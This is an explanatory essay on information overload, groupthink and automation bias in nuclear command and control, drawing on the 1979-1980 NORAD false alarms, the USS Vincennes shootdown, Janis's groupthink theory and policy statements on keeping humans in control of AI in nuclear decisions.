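# Information overload, groupthink and automation bias in human-machine nuclear decisions

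## How a nuclear decision is made and what machines contribute to it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to reply with nuclear weapons, and send the order to the crews who would carry it out. Satellites and radars supply the first evidence, computers convert it into a readable form, and a few officers, advisers and finally a head of government judge what it means, sometimes with only minutes to do so. Research on judgment describes several ways in which people in that position go wrong. Under information overload, they receive more information than they can process in the time they have, and their decisions get worse. In groupthink, a close-knit group strives for agreement and stops weighing alternatives. Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's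 output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. How much each of these matters in a nuclear crisis depends on who sees what information, when, and through which machine.

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, air and space systems, and the Pentagon is now replacing many of them. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that US doctrine uses "nuclear command and control" for the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations and "NC3" for the means of exercising it. Shanahan adds that even the most complete official descriptions leave out many ordinary military and intelligence networks that feed into the nuclear ones.

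### From launch to order

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee after a run of false alarms, is an old but good public guide to the warning stage. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and the system compares that signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Ground radars then look for the missile itself in flight. In 1980, a radar called Pave Paws would have found submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would have found intercontinental missiles several minutes after launch.

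Four command posts received the results: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose computers processed it and sent the results to the other three.

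When anything suspicious appeared, the duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat was present. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It included more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order early steps to help forces survive. The next level was the missile attack conference, which included the president.

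Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Over those eighteen months they also held four threat assessment conferences, and as of October 1980 no one had ever convened a missile attack conference. Routine conferences were so frequent because the satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and other heat sources on the ground and in the atmosphere resemble one. In early 1980 duty officers were holding about twelve routine conferences a day, and in their experience an alarm was nearly always something other than an attack.

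If an alarm were not dismissed, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military advisers, who would describe and assess the attack. The head of Strategic Command, which has since taken over SAC's nuclear role, would explain the options for a response, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2024). The advisers would then transmit the president's order. The president needs neither their agreement nor that of Congress, according to an earlier edition of the primer quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

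Most published figures for the time available come from the Senate report and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an annotated collection of declassified documents.

| What the figure measures | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a Soviet land-based intercontinental missile | about 30 | Hart and Goldwater |
| Warning from infrared satellites | 25 to 30 | National Security Archive |
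| Warning from BMEWS radars, early 1960s | about 15 | National Security Archive |
| Warning of a submarine launch off the coast, 1960s radars | 3 to 7 | National Security Archive |
| President's time to order retaliation | 3 to 7 | Robert Gates's memoir, in National Security Archive |

The last row is the least well supported. Gates, a former CIA director, gives the range in passing while retelling a colleague's story, and it is not an official allotment. The table's figures also date from the Cold War. Flight times for the same missiles will not have changed much, because they depend on distance and physics, but the human steps may take more or less time today. If satellites give close to thirty minutes of warning and radar gives fifteen, perhaps half the flight is over before both kinds of evidence exist. NORAD's judgment, the conferences, the president's decision and the transmission of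 the order must all fit into the remaining time.

The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, which means ordering retaliation after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. A president who waits for detonations has more time but may lose land-based missiles and command posts. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, former missile launch officer Bruce Blair argued that when war planners adopted a "launch under attack" option in the late 1970s, they weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really in progress or had already struck. In other scenarios, Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks to decide.

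### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Officers rely most on a check called dual phenomenology. Before they believe in an attack, they look for it in two kinds of evidence that rest on different physics. A hot spot on the ground can trigger a false alarm in an infrared detector but returns no radar echo from the sky. In 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but the moon does not look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector. If the two kinds of sensor err independently, the chance that both raise the same false alarm at once is the product of two small probabilities. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced the opposite situation, when satellites reported launches that radar had not confirmed.

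Hart and Goldwater call the use of two independent streams of sensor data a "fundamental and critical design feature" and a cross-check on ambiguous data. It does not prevent officers from taking precautionary steps on one indication, or on none from any sensor, as SAC did in 1980. The streams also stop being independent where they meet. A fault in the computers that combine or forward the data can produce a false indication of an attack even when every sensor is working perfectly, as happened in the best-documented American alarms.

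### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, a simulated attack appeared by mistake on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. The screens showed a mass raid, including more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and began the procedures for a real attack. The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference.

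Data coming directly from the sensors exposed the alarm as false. Within sixty seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced, and NORAD staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected none of the launches shown on the display and the radars had found no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody convened a missile attack conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment at eight minutes after the test data appeared, though the two accounts may refer to different moments.

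Accounts also differ on how far the forces reacted. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no nuclear force had gone to higher alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is strengthened by his having written it within two weeks of the event with the records at hand, but his memorandum also lists reassuring points to make to Congress and the press.

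According to the National Security Archive, the false alarm occurred when software for testing NORAD's computers crossed into the live display in a way NORAD could not later reproduce. Newspapers instead blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the funding. After the alarm they got an off-site test facility, which GAO, Congress's auditing agency, expected to prevent a repetition (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

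The false alarms of the following summer arose downstream of both the sensors and NORAD's screens. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the timeline, and the Senate report explains the reasoning. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw nothing on their screens. In under two minutes SAC nonetheless ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines, because its duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of attack. The display cleared, but six minutes after the first indication it showed 2,020 missiles that BMEWS had supposedly detected.

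Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles. The duty officer there opened a missile display conference, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles appeared, all marked as having already landed. Hart and Goldwater report that by then every command post was convinced the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any sequence expected in an attack, and the displays differed between posts. The duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Because that conference was under way, the Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for takeoff, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was coming. The conference ended thirty-two minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood down a minute later.

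Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after seventeen minutes. Engineers had installed an automatic interrupt after June 3 to stop exactly this error, and it did not work. (GAO counts June 6 as a fifth threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, records that the alarm stayed below that level, which supports the Senate's count of four.)

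The investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's results as messages for the other posts. NORAD continuously sent a message to confirm that the lines were open, using the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the missile counts. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it was unaffected, and NORAD had no screen showing its outgoing messages. It has since added one and changed the format of the continuous message. SAC also changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer first compares NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

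These alarms were easy to recognize as false because a quick check of the sensors showed no launch. An alarm is harder to assess when the missiles are real. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes a night that March when the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the computed range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers had to wait five minutes before they could tell that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

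Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the electronic warnings to be false. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because starting aircraft engines in response to a false alarm is a premature reaction but still far from a launch order. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive reports, points out that the alarms did not coincide with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, when officers on edge might have read the same screens differently. Hart and Goldwater also doubted whether controllers who were busy hunting for an error could have handled a real attack that followed it. Brown told Carter that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not lead people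 to ignore a real one.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly received a call at 3 a.m. warning of 250 Soviet missiles, then a second raising the number to 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The date remains unsettled because Gates's memoir links the story to the exercise data of November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more plausible because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, whereas the November alarm lasted only six minutes. If the story is accurate, the warning came closer to the president than the formal record of conferences indicates.

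### What machines do in the chain, and what they might do

A machine can contribute to a nuclear decision by detecting, by summarising or assessing what other machines have detected, or by recommending what to do. In 1980 sensors did the detecting, and NORAD's computers summarised radar and satellite data as a count of missiles. People made the assessment, and no computer in the Senate's account recommended anything. The term "decision support system" covers software that summarises, assesses or recommends, as long as a person decides, so a claim that AI will "support" nuclear decisions could refer to any of these tasks.

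Some automation already used for detection counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop where thirty officials and specialists broadly agreed that parts of the American system already use AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. Shanahan wrote three months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The two accounts probably differ because they define AI differently. The workshop's definition included "classic AI", meaning software that follows programmed rules, for instance to fuse data from several command centers for early warning. Computers similar to NORAD's in 1980 might meet that definition. The report says that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning, in which software finds patterns in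 training data, and that it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative models like ChatGPT. Both statements are informed conjecture, and much of the existing equipment is too old to run such systems.

Official plans for AI are clearest on summarising and assessing information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He was announcing an intention and did not specify in that statement which decisions or software he meant. Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions indirectly. An image-recognition program in an ordinary intelligence unit, or a language model that helps an analyst draft an assessment, can shape the information that reaches the president without anyone in the nuclear chain of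 command knowing that a machine was involved. He wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments behind nuclear options. He judged the language models of 2025 too brittle for such work, but untraceable influence remains a problem even as models improve.

None of these official statements describes a machine in service that recommends whether to launch. The workshop participants placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses, because the stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have less chance to check the output. Supporters hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time to decide, although there are other ways to do that. Some participants feared that it would instead encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict. Nobody has tested either prediction in a real nuclear crisis. The participants knew of no American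 guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

### Commitments to human control

Governments have been more willing to say what AI will not do. In a 2022 working paper at the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI. A draft of the later American declaration on responsible military AI contained nearly the same sentence, but Shanahan points out that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must not replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. That left Russia as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without such a political statement. None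 of these statements is legally binding.

The Trump administration has kept to this position. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defense official told *The Washington Post* in February 2026 that Pentagon policy still required "a human in the loop" on all decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons, and that no policy to hand the decision to AI was under consideration. With a human in the loop, a machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it.

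These commitments differ in scope. The 2024 and 2026 statements concern the launch decision itself, the step governments least wanted to automate. They would allow a president to approve a strike after spending four minutes on an assessment that software had written and no one had checked. Whether the 2022 wording would allow this depends on what counts as "control and involvement" in informing a decision, and the workshop participants found no agreed understanding of what such promises mean in practice.

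## Information overload and the limits of attention in a crisis

Anyone who promises human control assumes that people can take in the information on which they decide. Under information overload they cannot, because there is too much of it for the time and capacity they have. If *n* reports arrive and a person needs *t* seconds on average to read and judge each one, overload begins when *n* × *t* exceeds *T*, the number of seconds until the decision is due. Ninety reports at ten seconds each take fifteen minutes, so an officer who has only ten minutes must leave a third of them unread or judge them all hastily. Schick and colleagues, writing about accounting in 1990, defined overload in much this way, as a demand for processing time that exceeds the supply.

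The formula represents a person's capacity by *t*, which practice shortens and noise, fatigue and interruptions lengthen. It leaves out memory. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so someone who has to compare a dozen reports may lose track even without a deadline.

Volume here means the number of things a person has to judge, which can be small even when the figures on a screen are large. When SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles in June 1980, the duty officer had one number to read. Comparing several displays that disagreed was harder.

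Because the definition of overload includes worse decisions, using overload to explain a mistake can be circular. After a mistake in a busy control room, an investigator may infer overload from the mistake and then use overload to explain it. To avoid this, the investigator has to establish, separately from the outcome, how much information the person had to handle, how much time they had and what other tasks they were doing. The investigator also has to give some reason to think the same person would have done better with less information or more time.

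That last condition also separates overload from other difficulties of a crisis. Evidence is ambiguous when it supports more than one reading, and studying it for longer does not help. In March 1980, when a Soviet test missile might have been heading for Alaska, American officers had to wait for its path to settle the question, though they did not have too many reports. When information is missing, people need more of it. *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023), a Chatham House paper on the psychology of nuclear policy, gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which each government's confidence rested on incomplete intelligence about the other.

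Stress reduces a person's capacity to process information, so it can cause overload at a volume that a calm person would manage. It can also occur without overload, since someone with only one report to read can still be frightened. A single convincing forgery may be enough for an adversary to deceive defenders, but an adversary could also overload them on purpose by sending more information than they can check. Several of these difficulties can occur together, and it matters which one dominates, because extra data relieves a shortage of information but makes overload worse.

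### Does more information first help and then harm?

In the usual theory of overload, decision quality follows an upside-down U as the amount of information grows. A person who knows almost nothing decides badly, and each new fact helps at first. Past some point, further facts take up more attention than they are worth, and decisions get worse.

The psychologist Harold Schroder and colleagues set out the theory in 1967. It drew on a 1965 experiment by Streufert and Schroder, in which groups played a tactical game about invading an island while the experimenters varied how much information they received. Each group consisted of people who had scored either very high or very low on tests of abstract thinking. The experimenters counted "integrations", meaning decisions that players based on their other decisions. In both kinds of group, the count rose as the amount of information increased,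 then fell. The abstract thinkers reached a higher peak, but at the same information load as the others.

The experiment supports an inverted U for integration, but integration is not the same as decision quality. A group can connect many decisions and still choose badly, and a duty officer who learns that no sensor has detected a launch needs very little integration to dismiss an alarm.

Iselin, an accounting researcher, gave a reason in 1996 why quality might follow a similar curve. Relevant facts reduce uncertainty, but each one tends to add less than the one before. Every fact also takes effort to process, whether or not it is relevant. In symbols, the quality of a decision based on *n* facts is

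Q(*n*) = B(*n*) − C(*n*),

where B is the benefit from reduced uncertainty and C is the cost of processing. Quality peaks where the next fact would cost as much as it contributes. If the facts are irrelevant, B stays flat and quality falls from the very first one. If they are all relevant and quick to read, the peak may lie beyond any volume that the person ever meets. On this account the inverted U is one possible result among several, and its shape depends on the information.

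In early warning, information that looks repetitive can be the most valuable. Under dual phenomenology, a radar report that confirms a satellite report takes time to read but greatly reduces uncertainty. If officers had to discard repeated information, they would lose their best check.

The trade magazine Lab Manager reports a series of experiments in which Samantha Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh gave people simple causal models, accounts of what leads to what, for decisions such as buying a house or choosing a college. Adding a little more detail than the decision required made even a very simple model almost useless. This fits Iselin's prediction for irrelevant facts. It fits less well with the idea that people cope until the volume of information becomes large, because so little detail was added.

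Research on the related idea of choice overload gives a reason for caution. According to this hypothesis, people who face more options become less motivated to choose or less satisfied with their choice. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero. However, some experiments had found strong harm and others had found that more options helped, so the number of options may still matter in some circumstances. The hypothesis also concerns motivation and satisfaction rather than accuracy, so the meta-analysis cannot settle whether too much information makes decisions less accurate.

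Arnold (2023), a systematic review of ways to prevent information overload at work, cites research in which overload affected the quality of individuals' decisions. Much of the evidence on overload comes from surveys and laboratory tasks, and field experiments are rare. In accounting studies, the most common task is to predict from financial ratios whether a company will fail. Comparing two amounts of information can show which works better, but an experiment needs at least three to show that decision quality rises and then falls. The evidence is good enough to take harm from surplus information seriously, but it does not establish where decision quality peaks, so nobody could use it to calculate how many reports a warning officer should receive.

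People may also be poor at noticing when additional information has stopped helping them. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp observed that clinicians usually become much more confident between first approaching a case and writing their report. In an experiment published in 1965, he found that more information about a case raised confidence more than accuracy. This problem differs from overload because it can occur without time pressure or a fall in accuracy. It means that a decision-maker's feeling of being well informed is weak evidence that the last few reports improved the decision. Oskamp studied clinical judgment, in which a psychologist interprets a person's life, so the size of the effect may differ for officers reading radar. He also noted earlier studies in which experienced psychologists were less confident in their diagnoses than inexperienced ones, so the problem may be worse for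 some people than others.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying some 290 people, near the Strait of Hormuz. No nuclear weapon was involved, but the case is unusually useful because the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays, recorded what its sensors detected. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

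When the airliner took off, the *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats. Captain William Rogers was also responsible for two other American warships and for a helicopter that had come under fire. An Iranian patrol plane to the west could have guided an attack. One of the ship's two guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at thirty knots to aim the other, and equipment fell in the control room. The airliner had come from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft, where Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, and Rogers knew of the aircraft as a possible threat for only about three minutes and forty seconds of that time.

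The crew made two main errors. An operator saw a military identification code appear once and announced an F-14, although Flight 655 was transmitting only a civilian code. Fogarty found that the operator had left his equipment set to the airfield's range for almost ninety seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, a sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was late.

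The second error concerned altitude. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily, from 8,400 feet at 25 nautical miles from the ship to 12,950 feet at ten, when the first missile was fired. One operator recalled 12,000 feet at 25 miles and 7,800 at ten. Some of these memories may have formed after the missile hit, since Fogarty found that another crew member's figure of 7,800 feet matched the altitude of the falling wreckage. But several people reported a descent before Rogers fired. The loudest was the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates on the internal circuit whenever there was a gap and was reportedly yelling by the end. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that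 could not show altitude in real time.

Overload describes the captain's situation well. He had several urgent tasks, very little time and no room to check what his staff told him. The adviser also had competing tasks, coordinating air defence for the ship and the wider force while talking on the radio. Overload describes the coordinator's situation less well, because he had one aircraft to follow and his own console showed it climbing. The Navy's medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously makes the evidence fit. Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility. The coordinator may have called out the range, which was falling, and others took it for altitude, or he may have confused the two himself. Overload is therefore a better explanation for the failure to catch the error than for the error itself.

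David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft with less advanced equipment and judged it harmless. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet, emitted no fighter radar signal and was not on course to pass close to his ship. Carlson was not in a gunfight, which fits the overload explanation, but the aircraft's course also gave him less reason to expect an attack.

Cox gives a different account of the altitude error. The computers had first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then changed its number to 4131. Cox says Rogers asked about 4474 and was given correct data about another aircraft, an American jet descending towards its carrier at 450 knots. The US Department of Defense investigation found that, in the minute before the decision, an operator briefly selected a track 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, which fits Cox's account. The ship's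 later report gave the supposed fighter's speed as 445 knots, whereas the airliner was flying at about 380. But the aircraft the operator selected was at 11,900 feet, well above the altitudes the crew remembered. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over the discarded number. If Cox is right, the radar data were correct, but the system's renumbering helped cause the crew to attribute them to the wrong aircraft.

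Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reports of descent were unlikely to have been decisive, because the first came only twenty to thirty seconds before the decision and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But Rogers had let the aircraft pass the twenty-mile point at which he had planned to fire, so he had not yet made up his mind when the reports began. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone.

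The officers believed one another about the aircraft's altitude instead of a machine that was right. Whatever part overload played in that error, automation bias was not needed for it, because the officers did not give the machine too much weight. The role of automation bias is less clear in the mistaken identification, which began when a person assigned a machine's readout to the wrong aircraft.

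### Does a president have too much information or too little?

A president deciding on retaliation seems to have too little information rather than too much. Satellites and radars produce a great deal of data, but staff compress it into a short spoken briefing. At a typical 150 words a minute, a three-minute briefing would have to cover the attack, the assessment and the options in 450 words. If so, a theory of overload misdescribes the president's situation. Messmer and colleagues consulted 35 former officials and experts from thirteen countries, then chose four subjects to concentrate on: overconfidence, miscommunication, errors, and public and political attention. Overload was not one of them, though they do discuss incomplete information and acute time pressure.

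In a crisis that lasts for days, a president may well receive more information than anyone could read. In a fast attack, the president receives only a short briefing, but it can be short because other people are overloaded. If analysts and watch officers have more to judge than they can manage, they leave things out, and the president cannot tell what is missing.

The crew of the *Vincennes* had a superior in roughly this position. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded American forces in the Gulf, was aboard another ship without a usable live data link. The military code had appeared only once, but an operator labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the large screen, and the crew then told Less that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that they intended to fire. He agreed, on condition that they warn the aircraft first. Their short, clear message left out that the identification rested on a momentary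 signal and that the radar showed a steady climb. An officer on the *Vincennes* had stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him. Less did not mention this doubt when he gave his reasons for agreeing.

So a decision-maker can have too little information because people lower down have too much. However, lost detail does not prove overload, because detail can also be lost without a flood of data. On the *Sides*, which was not in a gunfight, two sailors identified the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims. One of them recalled that they had told the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it. Cox adds that Carlson never sent his own correct assessment to the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its radar gave it a better picture than his.

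The claim that information overload impairs nuclear decisions remains an inference. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on using AI in nuclear targeting, reasonably names overload as one of five pitfalls for decision-makers, but the experiments described here involved games, household choices, financial figures and clinical cases. Messmer and colleagues point out that few well-documented, unclassified nuclear cases exist. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are some evidence against the inference, because officers reached the right conclusion despite having contradictory displays and only minutes to judge them. However, those officers were not in a serious crisis and had a simple test to apply.

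Researchers would need records of full-scale exercises to find out whether staff overload would deprive a president of important facts. They could compare what the sensors showed, what the watch officers doubted and what the person playing the president heard, while varying the number of reports and the time allowed. The answer would affect what to buy and what to change, because another sensor could help if the staff never had the facts but might make the briefing worse if they had the facts and lost track of them in the rush.

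## Groupthink and what research says about the theory

A leader can miss an important fact, even when the staff have had plenty of time to read it, if the person who knows it keeps quiet. In 1961 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote a memorandum objecting strongly to a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, but he raised only a few timid questions at the White House meetings. The landing was a disaster, and Kennedy asked afterwards how he and his advisers could have been so stupid.

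In *Groupthink* (1971), the psychologist Irving Janis looked for an answer in how the group worked, since its members were plainly not stupid. He blamed their striving for agreement, and chose the word "groupthink" to sound like something from George Orwell's *1984*.

### Janis's model

Janis described a causal chain, which he extended over the following decade. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lists the conditions at its start. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, meaning that its members are attached to one another or to the group. Cohesion alone is not enough. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushes a preferred solution, if it has no methodical way of deciding, or if its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also raises the risk, especially when members see little hope of improving on the leader's idea,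 or when a moral dilemma or recent failures have shaken their confidence.

Janis argued that under these conditions, members begin to seek agreement for its own sake, and eight symptoms appear. He illustrated the symptoms mainly with the Bay of Pigs invasion, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor.

| Symptom | Example from Janis |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The admiral at Pearl Harbor joked about having lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers |
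| Explaining away warnings | Officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks, and if not, four more weeks |
| Belief in the group's own morality | President Johnson's advisers weighed civilian deaths as one item on a checklist of targets |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Kennedy's advisers assumed that Castro's air force and army were feeble |
| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted a doubtful aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
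| Self-censorship | Schlesinger held back in meetings the objections he had put in writing |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and two of his cabinet secretaries held different assumptions about the invasion plan |
| "Mindguards", who shield the group from bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop pressing his doubts |

According to Janis, a group with most of these symptoms decides badly in predictable ways. It discusses only a few options, often just two. It does not reconsider its first choice when new risks emerge, or look for ways to reduce the drawbacks of a rejected option. Members consult few experts, prefer evidence that supports their plan and prepare no fallback. Janis thought they do this to keep up one another's morale. People who share responsibility for a momentous decision feel less anxious when everyone agrees, and a single open doubt can bring the anxiety back.

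Janis proposed nine remedies. The leader should ask every member to act as a critic, accept criticism in turn, and avoid stating a preference at the start. Separate groups under different leaders should work on the same question. Members should discuss the group's ideas with trusted colleagues, and outside experts should attend meetings and challenge the core members. At each meeting someone should play devil's advocate, a practice later researchers have tested. The group should spend a good deal of time studying a rival's warning signals and possible intentions, split into subgroups from time to time, and hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before it commits to a decision. Janis conceded that open debate can take too long when a decision is needed immediately in a crisis, and that consulting more people increases the risk of leaks.

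### Other reasons why people agree

A quiet meeting is weak evidence of groupthink, because people keep quiet for several reasons. Some obey a superior whether or not the decision seems right. Others conform in the ordinary way, going along with the group in public, perhaps to avoid ridicule, though they may disagree in private. In groupthink as Janis described it, members have absorbed the group's norms so thoroughly that they stop looking for objections and come to believe in the plan. People may also agree because the evidence is good, as they did when American command posts dismissed the missile warnings of June 1980.

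Janis argued for treating groupthink and fear of punishment separately because group cohesion should affect them in opposite ways. As a group becomes more cohesive, its members feel more accepted and worry less about being punished for speaking up, so silence out of fear should become rarer. But members also become more reluctant to cause disunity, so groupthink should become more common. An investigator who wants to distinguish the two therefore has to find out what members thought in private.

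By that test, Schlesinger is an awkward example for the theory. He had already put his objections on paper, and Robert Kennedy had told him that the president had made up his mind. Schlesinger was deferring to a decision he still thought wrong. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and found public agreement without private acceptance in both the Bay of Pigs and the Vietnam decisions. In four other decisions that McCauley attributed to groupthink, members apparently believed in what they had agreed to.

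### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

Janis's best evidence is a comparison between two decisions by nearly the same people. In 1961 Kennedy asked sceptical questions about the invasion, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately instead of asking whether anyone shared it. At the most important meeting he called for votes and did not call on Schlesinger. After Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan, Kennedy moved to the next item without inviting discussion. Secretary of State Dean Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group, including his own intelligence chief.

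In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, Kennedy again relied on a small circle of advisers but changed the procedure. Janis drew many of his remedies from what the group did. Since its membership had hardly changed, Janis credited the new procedure with the better result. The comparison rules out the idea that the advisers of 1961 were simply incompetent, but it cannot isolate the effect of the procedure. By 1962 the Bay of Pigs had given the same men reason to distrust confident plans. They were also responding to a Soviet move instead of judging a plan that an agency had already prepared.

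McCauley also divided the 1962 deliberations into two decisions. The group first settled quickly on a tough military response, a decision he classed as groupthink. It then carefully considered what form the response should take and chose a naval blockade. If he is right, Janis's example of good deliberation began after the group had ruled out a purely diplomatic answer.

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the 1962 meetings, and the tapes partly support Janis, because people disagreed openly and at length. But on October 27 the person holding out against the majority was Kennedy, who could overrule it. He argued for trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, against the advice of most of the group. That evening he and a few advisers took one of the most important steps, agreeing to give Moscow a private assurance about the missiles in Turkey, and they kept it from the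 others. Both Kennedy's power over the group and the secrecy of this step fit poorly with the idea that wider discussion produced the outcome.

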